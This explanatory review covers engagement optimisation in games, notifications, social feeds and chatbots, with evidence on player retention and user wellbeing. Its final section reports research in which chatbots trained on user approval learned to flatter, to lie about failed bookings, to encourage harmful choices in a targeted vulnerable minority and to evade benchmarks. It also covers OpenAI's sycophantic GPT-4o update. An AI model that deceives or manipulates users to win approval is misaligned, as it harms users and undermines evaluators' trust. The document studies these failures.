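As the company had feared, players needed fewer extras in each round, but they played enough additional rounds to spend more overall. They also became more willing to pay at gates. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that people who have been making progress are more eager to continue.

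After 30 days, players with easier boards had played about ten more rounds on average. Using industry averages, Ascarza and colleagues roughly estimate that these players brought in 7 or 8 cents more each, about a fifth of it from advertising. That adds up to a lot of money for a game with millions of players. The increase could be easy to miss in a test because only about 4% of players spend anything, so EA's finding of no significant change in revenue doesn't necessarily conflict with this estimate.

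Different players produced the largest gains in progress and in revenue. Players who had been stuck on a level for many rounds responded strongly by playing more, but produced the smallest revenue increase of the groups studied. Previous spenders produced more than twice the average revenue increase, although they didn't play more than other treated players. A company would therefore help stuck players first to maximise play, but previous spenders first to maximise revenue.

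This company's rule responded to a fall in play only by making the game easier. *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) presents a method, EDDA, that can adjust difficulty in either direction. If a player's play time keeps falling during a single challenge, EDDA treats the challenge as too hard and makes it easier. If their average play time falls from one challenge to the next, it treats the game as too easy and makes it harder. It mostly changes things like enemies' strength or accuracy, because players would notice changes to their own visible statistics.

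Mi and Gao had 100 people aged 19 to 29 play seven prototype games for six weeks, spending two weeks each with full EDDA, a simpler version and no adjustment. Full EDDA produced the most play time in every game and the highest scores on a questionnaire about immersion, presence, flow and absorption, so engagement rose both as time spent and as reported experience. The significance tests appear to treat the seven games as the cases rather than the 100 players, so they provide little evidence about how much individuals differed.

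EDDA's signal is also ambiguous, since a student who plays less because she has exams looks the same as one who plays less because she is stuck. EDDA could therefore make the game easier for a student who wasn't finding it too hard.

### Matching players to keep them playing

In a game between two people, difficulty depends mainly on the opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill because their designers assume that people prefer fair games. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposes engagement-optimised matchmaking, which instead pairs players to minimise the total number expected to leave.

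For each possible pair, the matchmaker uses the players' skill ratings to predict who will win. It also predicts how likely each player is to leave after each result, based partly on their recent matches. It then pairs everyone in the waiting pool to minimise the sum of the players' predicted risks of leaving.

A matchmaker that aims to keep people playing can favour unfair matches, as the churn figures that Chen and colleagues give for one EA game show. About 2.7% of players stopped playing for a week after two losses and then a win, compared with 5.1% after three losses. The figures were 3.7% after three wins and 4.9% after two wins and then a loss. Suppose Ann has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. If Ann wins their match instead of Ben, his risk of leaving rises by 1.2 percentage points, but hers falls by 2.4. The matchmaker therefore has a reason to pair Ann with a player like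 Ben who is weaker than she is.

Chen and colleagues also considered a simpler case, in which a player's risk of leaving depends only on whether she wins, loses or draws. Equal-skill matching is best if a win and a loss together carry more risk than two draws, and worst if they carry less. This result depends on equally skilled players drawing more often than mismatched ones. But in the EA game, about 20% of matches were draws whatever the difference in skill, so in this simpler case the choice of opponent would not change the total risk.

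The evidence for the full method comes from a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. On average, the method kept 0.7% more players after each round than skill-based matching did, although it kept slightly fewer in the smallest player pool. The simulation favoured the method because simulated players left at exactly the rates the matchmaker's own model predicted, which real players would not always do.

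Chen and colleagues calculate that the advantage would grow to 15% after 20 rounds. But only about 52% of the simulated players continued after each round, and at that rate about two in a million would still be playing after 20.

Chen and colleagues note that a company could target playing time or spending instead of churn. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* describes later modelling work that also found a conflict between fairness and retention. Evenly matched players lose about half the time, and a short run of losses can make some of them quit.

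Tests on players of the shooting game series Call of Duty support skill-based matching. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) describes a North American test in which the publisher loosened skill matching for some players. Those players quit more matches and were less likely to return than the control group. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*, an early-2024 test loosened skill matching for half of the players, and return rates fell for 90% of them. In this game, a matchmaker designed for retention might therefore choose many of the same matches as one designed for fairness.

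### Choosing reminders

Games can only adjust difficulty for people who are already playing, but notifications can reach people who have stopped. Duolingo, the language-learning app, uses a bandit algorithm to choose among pre-written practice reminders. The algorithm is rewarded when the learner completes a lesson, as Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains.

A reminder sent only to people who would probably have practised anyway can look more effective than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people with long streaks practise after a message about their streak, and 59% would have practised after any other message. Among new learners, 10% practise after a general message, and 8% would have practised after any other. The streak message has a much higher success rate, but it adds only one percentage point, while the general message adds two. Duolingo's engineers therefore compared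 each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

They also found that people responded less to a reminder they had seen recently. An ordinary bandit would keep repeating the most successful message until it stopped working. Duolingo's version temporarily lowers a message's score after sending it, using the forgetting curve that the company uses to schedule vocabulary practice.

The company trained the system on about 200 million reminders and reported that it brought tens of thousands of new learners back to their lessons. The reward counted completed lessons but didn't measure what people learned from them.

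An agent that aims for long-term retention has some reason to hold back. Twitter's engineers used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications and improved retention in a live test. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues note in *Is now a good time?* that people who get too many notifications may turn them off. An agent rewarded only for the next click would ignore this risk.

Clicks can also greatly overstate how much a notification changes what people do. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports on a system that chose the content, timing and channel of messages to 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app. The researchers work for Aampe, a company that provides such systems. For 11 months, 90% of these users got messages from the system and 10% got the app's usual messages.

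During the first four months, when marketers kept adding and revising material, days on which people opened the app directly from a notification rose by 65.3%. Days with any activity rose by 2.8%, and days with a conversion, the kind of event closest to a purchase, rose by only 0.3%. Many of the people who clicked would probably have used the app that day anyway. During the next seven months, the system ran without new material. App opens were still 57% higher, but conversions were only 0.2% higher, with a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points, so there may have been no gain.

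### What companies say they use

Learned notifications are the best-documented use of these methods. Jeunen and colleagues list published work from LinkedIn, Meta, Netflix and Pinterest, among others. In 2026, CX Dive reported that the retention figure Duolingo watches most is the share of current daily users who come back the next day. Co-founder Luis von Ahn said that small changes in this figure compound. For example, if 90% of users return each day, the average unbroken run is 10 days, and at 91% it is about 11. Duolingo also applies bandit algorithms to revenue, according to an engineer's QCon AI conference biography.

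Activision openly uses skill in matchmaking, although its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes connection quality as the most critical factor. In October 2025 the company announced that Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would launch with minimal skill matching by default, after players responded well to it in a public trial, as Windows Central's *Call of Duty* (2025) reported. Activision chose this default even though its own tests had found a different setting best for retention.

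Claims about hidden matchmaking and difficulty adjustment in other competitive games have much less support. In 2020, players sued EA, alleging that it secretly adjusted difficulty in the football game FIFA to sell loot boxes, which are packs of random items. PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* describes the theory that the system made footballers play worse than their listed abilities so that people would buy packs in the hope of getting better footballers.

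The players dropped the case in 2021. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* acknowledges that EA owns a patent on the technology, but says the company has never used it in FIFA or in its American football and ice hockey series, Madden and NHL. Owning the patent isn't evidence that EA used the technology. EA's denial is also consistent with the 2017 field test, which took place in a different kind of game.

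EA has given different accounts of the technology's purpose. A company statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *EA releases statement refuting claims of dynamic difficulty in FIFA 19* says that EA designed it to explore ways to help struggling players advance. Xue and colleagues say that the goal is to maximise engagement. On most levels, both goals may lead to the same easy board, but on the last level, engagement in the equations is higher if the player stays stuck.

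Some players of Marvel Rivals, a team shooter, similarly suspect that its matchmaking gives them an easy win after a losing streak and a hard match after a winning one. Endless Mode's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* (2025) quotes the developer, NetEase, as saying in August 2025 that the game "does not use EOMM". The same article, as carried by The A.V. Club, repeats the 2017 paper's line that equal-skill matching is "worst among all matchmaking schemes" but omits the condition attached to it. Streaks also happen by chance. A player with a 50% win rate will lose three games in a row one time in eight, and will often win the next one without any help.

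### Do people play more because they enjoy it?

The usual defence of optimising for engagement is that people play a game more when they enjoy it. Wang (2016), a manager at Google Play, advised developers that the length and frequency of sessions measure both engagement and how fun a game is. If that is right, a company that increases playing time is mostly giving people more of what they like.

Some evidence suggests that people play more when they find a game enjoyable or absorbing. Activision tried protecting only the weakest 25% of players while matching everyone else less strictly by skill, and players reported having less fun, according to Game Developer's *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the Bad Place*. A similar test of looser matching reduced the number of people playing. In Mi and Gao's experiment, people played longer in the versions they found more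 absorbing. A game that nobody enjoys will also struggle to keep players for months, however well it adjusts difficulty.

But people also play longer for other reasons, such as wanting to finish a level or keep a streak. Suppose one change to a game adds ten minutes a day because players like the new levels, and another adds ten minutes because they can't get past the old ones. The optimiser scores both changes the same. In the board-game experiment described earlier, enjoyment and replays didn't rise together across the three groups, so it doesn't support using replays as a measure of fun. To check, a company could ask a random sample of players how much they enjoyed each version, as Activision did.

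Students can enjoy lessons without learning enough from them. Settles explains in *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn* that students often quit when material is too difficult, while easy material may keep them engaged but challenges them less. Duolingo says it aims for lessons between these extremes.

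## Does more engagement mean that people are better off?

The idea that people play a game longer because they enjoy it depends on the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. If someone spends forty minutes a day on one app and five on another, they presumably get more out of the first. This assumption lets a company learn from every user without asking questions, and its engineers don't have to decide what is good for people.

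Revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they do, works well for many ordinary choices, but people also do things they would not choose in advance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who relies on revealed preference will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone moves it out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would more likely be what they wanted.

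### A tempting feed, step by step

Kleinberg and colleagues model this with a person scrolling through a feed. She has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead.

- With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.
- After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
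- Until then, each item is worth v on average.
- Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

The expected number of items she sees (T) and the expected value of the visit to her reflective self (S) are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wants, and the second covers the time after she has had enough, when only impulse keeps her scrolling.

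Suppose each item takes a minute, v is 1.3 and W is 1. One unit of S is then worth a minute of her other activities.

| Feed | p | q | Minutes per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 2 |
| Very tempting | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

A company that records only minutes can't tell the last two feeds apart, although one is worth nothing to the user and the other is the best of the four. If the company raises p further, to 0.8, a visit would leave her worse off by 1, so she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that when a company can change only how tempting its feed is, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user a value of exactly zero.

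Tempting content is often also better content. Suppose that v rises with temptation, from 1.3 when p is 0 towards 1.7 as p approaches 1. The value of a visit then rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, before falling to zero at a p of about 0.87. Visits get longer throughout, and last more than 16 minutes by that point. A company that increases engagement may therefore help its users for a while and then start to harm them, without seeing any change in the engagement trend.

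The company in this model wants to make its users happy and fails only because it misreads their behaviour. The problem can arise without greed, though greed could make it worse.

The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, which is debatable. Someone who plans to read serious news but enjoys cat videos all evening instead has not obviously made a mistake. The model also assumes that people predict their own lapses correctly, so they never open a feed that will leave them worse off on average. People who underestimate their lapses could lose more than the model allows.

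The equations do not show whether real feeds have become more tempting or more worthwhile. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds drift towards temptation because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Researchers have to test it by comparing what a feed shows people with what they say they want.

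### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the person, collected by a browser extension. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a random order.

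The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| The author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| The tweet made me angry | +0.27 |
| The tweet made me happy | +0.12 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
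| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The ranked feed was therefore clearly better if preference is judged by behaviour, but users themselves rated it only slightly better overall and worse for politics. This is decent evidence that what engages people can differ from what they want on reflection, though it doesn't show that people disliked the feed as a whole.

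Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Following people's considered wishes may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer, although the simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person.

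Survey answers have their own bias, since people may give the respectable answer, such as that they don't want angry tweets. The effects may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on hostility between political camps when it measured users' attitudes between two weeks and three months later. Of the evidence here, that experiment comes closest to a trial of changing a feed, but its result concerns political attitudes, not wellbeing. The audit describes Twitter in early 2023, and X may rank posts quite differently now.

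### Self-control and habit

People who use an app more than they would choose in advance should welcome help cutting down. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested this with about 2,000 American adults. An Android app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that use is habit-forming, since otherwise it should have returned to normal when the payments stopped.

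Other participants got a tool that let them set daily limits on each app, with no reward for using it. Some 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests that some didn't expect to stick to their own plans without it.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%.

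Using less improved people's wellbeing only slightly. Overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that researchers paid to cut back, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in the group with limits. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

These findings are consistent if the main harm of overuse is lost time. Allcott and colleagues put the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform's benefits to its American users are worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Similarly, the user of the "more tempting" feed in the worked example above stays longer than she would like, but her visit is still worth making.

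The 31% might be too high for today's apps, because the researchers guided participants through setting limits, which probably had a larger effect than an option buried in a settings menu would. It might also be too low, because the estimate rises when they weight the sample to resemble the American population, and feeds of short videos have spread widely since 2020.

The experiment measured whole apps, which is a bigger gap for anyone interested in adaptive agents. We can't tell from it how much of the 48 minutes comes from each of ranking algorithms, endless scrolling and friends' messages. Allcott and colleagues suggest a useful test for individual features: a feature is engaging if users choosing in advance would keep it, and addictive if they would remove it even though they use it in the moment. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend on an app, and the researchers say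 that more work on the difference would help courts as well as policymakers.

### Trials of quitting

Researchers can also pay people to leave a platform and see how they feel. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, discusses a trial published in 2020 that recruited 2,743 Facebook users. Among those willing to leave for less than $102, half stayed off Facebook for four weeks in return for payment. They became happier, more satisfied, less anxious and less depressed, though the improvements were small. They also knew less about politics than people who kept using it.

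The researchers then asked those who had left how much money they would want to stay away for another month. The median answer was about $86, down from $100 before the trial. Sunstein finds it puzzling that people would demand so much for a second month that would probably also improve their mood. They may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it a little. Or they may accept slightly more anxiety in exchange for news and contact with friends, in which case their choices reflect something that a mood questionnaire doesn't measure.

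The prices people put on a platform don't settle whether it makes them better off either. In Sunstein's national survey, the typical Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but would want $99 a month to give it up. He suspects that many people gave a low figure for using it as a protest against paying for something that had always been free.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, which found a smaller effect. The trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week so that everyone took part in a study about quitting.

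People who left Facebook for the longer period improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions.

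The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the trial found little evidence of harm, and noted that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms. Under the collaboration's terms, the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. Reason's conclusion seems fair for the average adult who gives up one app for a few weeks. The trial makes it hard to believe that Facebook alone was causing most adults serious distress in 2020.

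The result is weaker evidence about phones in general. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The trial therefore compared Instagram mainly with its competitors, several of which also rank content to hold attention. Participants also gave up both their friends' posts and the ranking algorithm, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

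Someone who quits alone also faces a disadvantage that she wouldn't face if everybody quit. Sunstein describes a study in which college students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram alone, but many would have paid for their whole community to leave. *World Happiness Report*, WellBeing International's article about the volume, puts those payments at $28 for a month without TikTok and $10 for a month without Instagram, and notes that nobody has replicated the study.

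Revealed preference can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. A student with perfect self-control may open TikTok every day because her friends are there, and still wish the app didn't exist. An agent rewarded for each return visit would count her as a satisfied user.

### Recorded play and wellbeing

In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) linked companies' records of play for two games with players' reports of how they felt. People who played more felt slightly better, but this could be because happier people had more time to play.

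*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) followed 38,935 adults who played one of seven games, including titles from Nintendo, Sony and EA. Participants answered three surveys about two weeks apart. The researchers looked at whether each person felt better or worse than usual after playing more than they usually did.

An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of positive and negative feelings, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. It also predicted a fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction, with a 95% interval that also included zero. Vuorre and colleagues estimate that a typical player would need to play about ten extra hours a day to notice a difference in mood.

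EA's difficulty optimiser increased playing time by 9% at most. For someone who plays an hour a day, that is about five more minutes, which on these figures would change her mood by less than 0.003 points. If such a system affects players' wellbeing, it probably does so by changing why they play or what they give up to play, rather than by adding minutes.

Vuorre and colleagues found signs that people's reasons for playing matter. A one-point increase in wanting to play for its own sake, on a seven-point scale, predicted life satisfaction 0.18 points higher. Feeling pressure to play predicted lower wellbeing. They call the evidence on motivation consistent, but only one of the four links they tested, between wanting to play and life satisfaction, had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

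The study does not show that games are harmless. At most 3% of the players the companies invited took part. Those who dropped out were younger, less satisfied with life and more likely to feel pressure to play, so the study lost some of the people one would worry about most. When the researchers tried different assumptions about the missing answers, the estimated effect of playing time changed from positive to negative. A typical player's daily average also varied by only about half an hour during the study, which left little variation from which to estimate an effect.

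Later studies of adults have mostly found the same thing. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) studied 703 American adults who had played 150 Nintendo Switch games for more than 140,000 hours in total. Playing time didn't predict wellbeing over any period from an hour to a year. Players' sense of whether gaming added value to their lives did predict it, although people who feel good may rate everything in their lives more highly.

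Ballou et al. (2026), in *All bang, little buck*, write that studies based on play records have "ruled out" a simple relationship between playing time and wellbeing. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the Switch study's tests of whether the effect was negligible were inconclusive. Most earlier studies also covered only one game or console at a time. *Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2025) provides the play records of about 2,000 people across Switch, Steam and Xbox, which should show more fully how much each person plays.

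Losing control over play seems to be different from playing a lot. Karl Landsteiner University's *Gaming* (2026) reports on a study of several thousand adolescents. Those who had cravings, or who kept playing despite the problems it caused, did worse on tests of thinking skills. Longer hours of play were weakly linked to better scores on some of the same skills. According to PsyPost's *Heavy video gaming is not linked to cognitive harm in teens*, the researchers believe that earlier studies had conflicting results because they counted people who had lost control and people who just played a lot as the same kind of heavy player. The study didn't measure wellbeing, and the link with thinking skills could run the other way, because adolescents who already struggle to concentrate may find it harder to stop playing.

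### Why studies reach different answers

The small effects in these trials are hard to reconcile with the alarm about teenagers. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) makes the strongest case for large harms. It uses surveys, companies' internal documents, correlations and experiments to argue that social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries. Its case includes direct harms such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail, which can be devastating for a minority of users while barely changing the average across all users.

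An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone gained 0.06, or that one person in ten gained 0.6 and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, a company that monitored only average wellbeing would overlook serious harm to a tenth of its users. The 2025 trial found hints of such differences, with larger Instagram effects among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. The trial also excluded anyone under 18, so its results can't refute claims about younger teenagers.

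The survey data on teenagers show larger differences. In a study of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost one point out of ten lower than girls who used it for less than an hour. Among boys outside Western Europe, the difference was close to zero. The heaviest users were more likely than light users to give their lives a very low score, but also more likely to give them a perfect ten.

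The teenage surveys may partly reflect unhappy teenagers going online more because they are unhappy. The 2025 trial gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so no simple correction can be applied to the teenage surveys. The World Happiness Report also says that a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as the one associated with low social media use. It notes that young people's wellbeing has not fallen in most of the world, although social media is just as common there.

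Reviews of the evidence don't settle the dispute, partly because reviewers use different sources. According to one chapter of the same volume, three prominent reports on social media and adolescents' mental health shared less than 1% of their sources.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting all kinds of use together. In Latin American data, use of platforms built for keeping in touch was associated with greater happiness, whereas heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be associated with less. A study of total screen time could find no effect because the two associations cancel out. The same may apply to conversations with chatbots, which people use both for practical help and for company.

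The teenagers in the international survey estimated their own hours, and people often misjudge how much they use a device. Company records solve that problem, but all of these studies still use questionnaires to measure wellbeing. People who have just given up Facebook know it and may expect to feel better. This was one reason the control group in the 2025 trial also quit for a week.

Finally, none of the quitting trials kept people away for more than six weeks, while a teenager may use a feed for years. The best evidence on a longer, more widespread change comes from a study, cited by Allcott and colleagues, of Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. It found that students' mental health got worse when the site arrived. Whole colleges gained access together, so the study could detect effects on social life that a trial of individual users would miss. Facebook had no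 news feed at the time, so an algorithm choosing posts to increase engagement can't have been the cause.

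## What happens when chatbots are optimised for users' reactions?

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes each reply for the person who will read it. A chatbot trained on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message, can therefore adjust much more than a feed can, including its facts, tone and advice. Better answers usually get better reactions, but a chatbot can also get them by flattering users, hiding mistakes or gradually changing what users want.

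### Why it can pay to change the user

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) analysed how the posts or videos that software selects for a feed gradually change what users like. They call this an induced preference shift. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people who have them watch for longer. A system rewarded for total watch time gains when users move towards those tastes.

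In an invented example, a woman watches for 6 minutes a day when an app shows her gardening videos and 4 when it shows her political arguments. Each week of political arguments makes her more interested in them, so she watches them for one more minute a day, until she reaches 10 minutes a day. Her interest in gardening stays the same.

| Period | Minutes watched, gardening only | Minutes watched, politics only |
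|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 42 | 28 |
| 5 weeks | 210 | 210 |
| 10 weeks | 420 | 553 |

A system that plans one week ahead shows a user gardening content, while one that plans ten weeks ahead shows her political arguments, because the minutes gained once her taste has changed make up for the early loss. The reward counts only minutes, so the system would make the same choice whether or not she was glad of her new interest.

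*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a definition that fits this case. It compares a system with one that the same training would produce if its choices couldn't affect users' later preferences. Then ten weeks of political arguments would bring only 280 minutes, so the system would stay with gardening. The real system's choice brings more minutes only because it changes her preferences. Nobody has to intend this, since a system can find the strategy by trial and error.

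Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement, meaning how much people used it, pushed users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, so planning less far ahead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. The simulated users followed a simple model of how preferences change, and the researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how often such harmful influence occurs in practice.

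### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated early on what this incentive can do to a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of the kinds of replies users liked and fewer of those they disliked, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

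They chose four settings in which a bad reply could earn approval.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
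| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

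The advice setting is closest to the gardening example. The simulated users were unsure what to do, and those who took the harmful step enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore got higher ratings by changing what users did. In the booking setting, it changed only what users believed, which worked because they couldn't see the error message.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only a small share of susceptible users. Each user had a short background, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when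 the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently because this earned the most approval, although nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. Useful personalisation works in the same way.

Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Scores often stayed about the same after training, and in the 2% version they did not differ from the original model's. An average can easily hide behaviour this selective. If a chatbot gave harmful replies in 80% of conversations with 2% of its users, only 1.6% of all its conversations would contain one. A benchmark may also lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

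Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the filter caught the lies and missed gentler attempts to talk users out of travelling, so the chatbot learned to make more of those attempts instead.

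When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent. But the result suggests that a developer can't rely on reading the reasoning to find the problem.

The experiment shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users respond as they did, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges were unstable and didn't increase the harm, so the prediction that planning further ahead increases harm remains untested here.

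Milder forms of the same effect have appeared with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on people's ratings led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The following year, OpenAI saw how training on users' thumbs-up ratings could affect a product with hundreds of millions of users.

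### Training on real users' reactions

Companies had been using real reactions for some time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app for talking to artificial friends and fictional characters, used them to increase retention. Chai trained a small model on up to 50 million partial conversations to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would reply again. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app sent the one this model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Each tenfold increase in training data brought a similar further gain in length.

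Irvine and colleagues argued that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot's replies captivating. But their simplest label counted the last reply in every conversation as a failure because no message followed it. If a reply gave a worried user the reassurance she needed and she went to bed, it would get the same label as one that bored someone into leaving. Their chatbot was primitive by current standards, but a developer could use the same label with any model.

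OpenAI was optimising for more than users' reactions when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

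A small change in weighting can be enough to do this. Suppose that the primary signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 7, while users score them at 6 and 9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.6 to 7.4. At 30%, the flattering reply wins by the same margin. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

The checks before launch had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up ratings and how much they used it. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users liked it. It later called that decision wrong, added sycophancy tests to its launch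 process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

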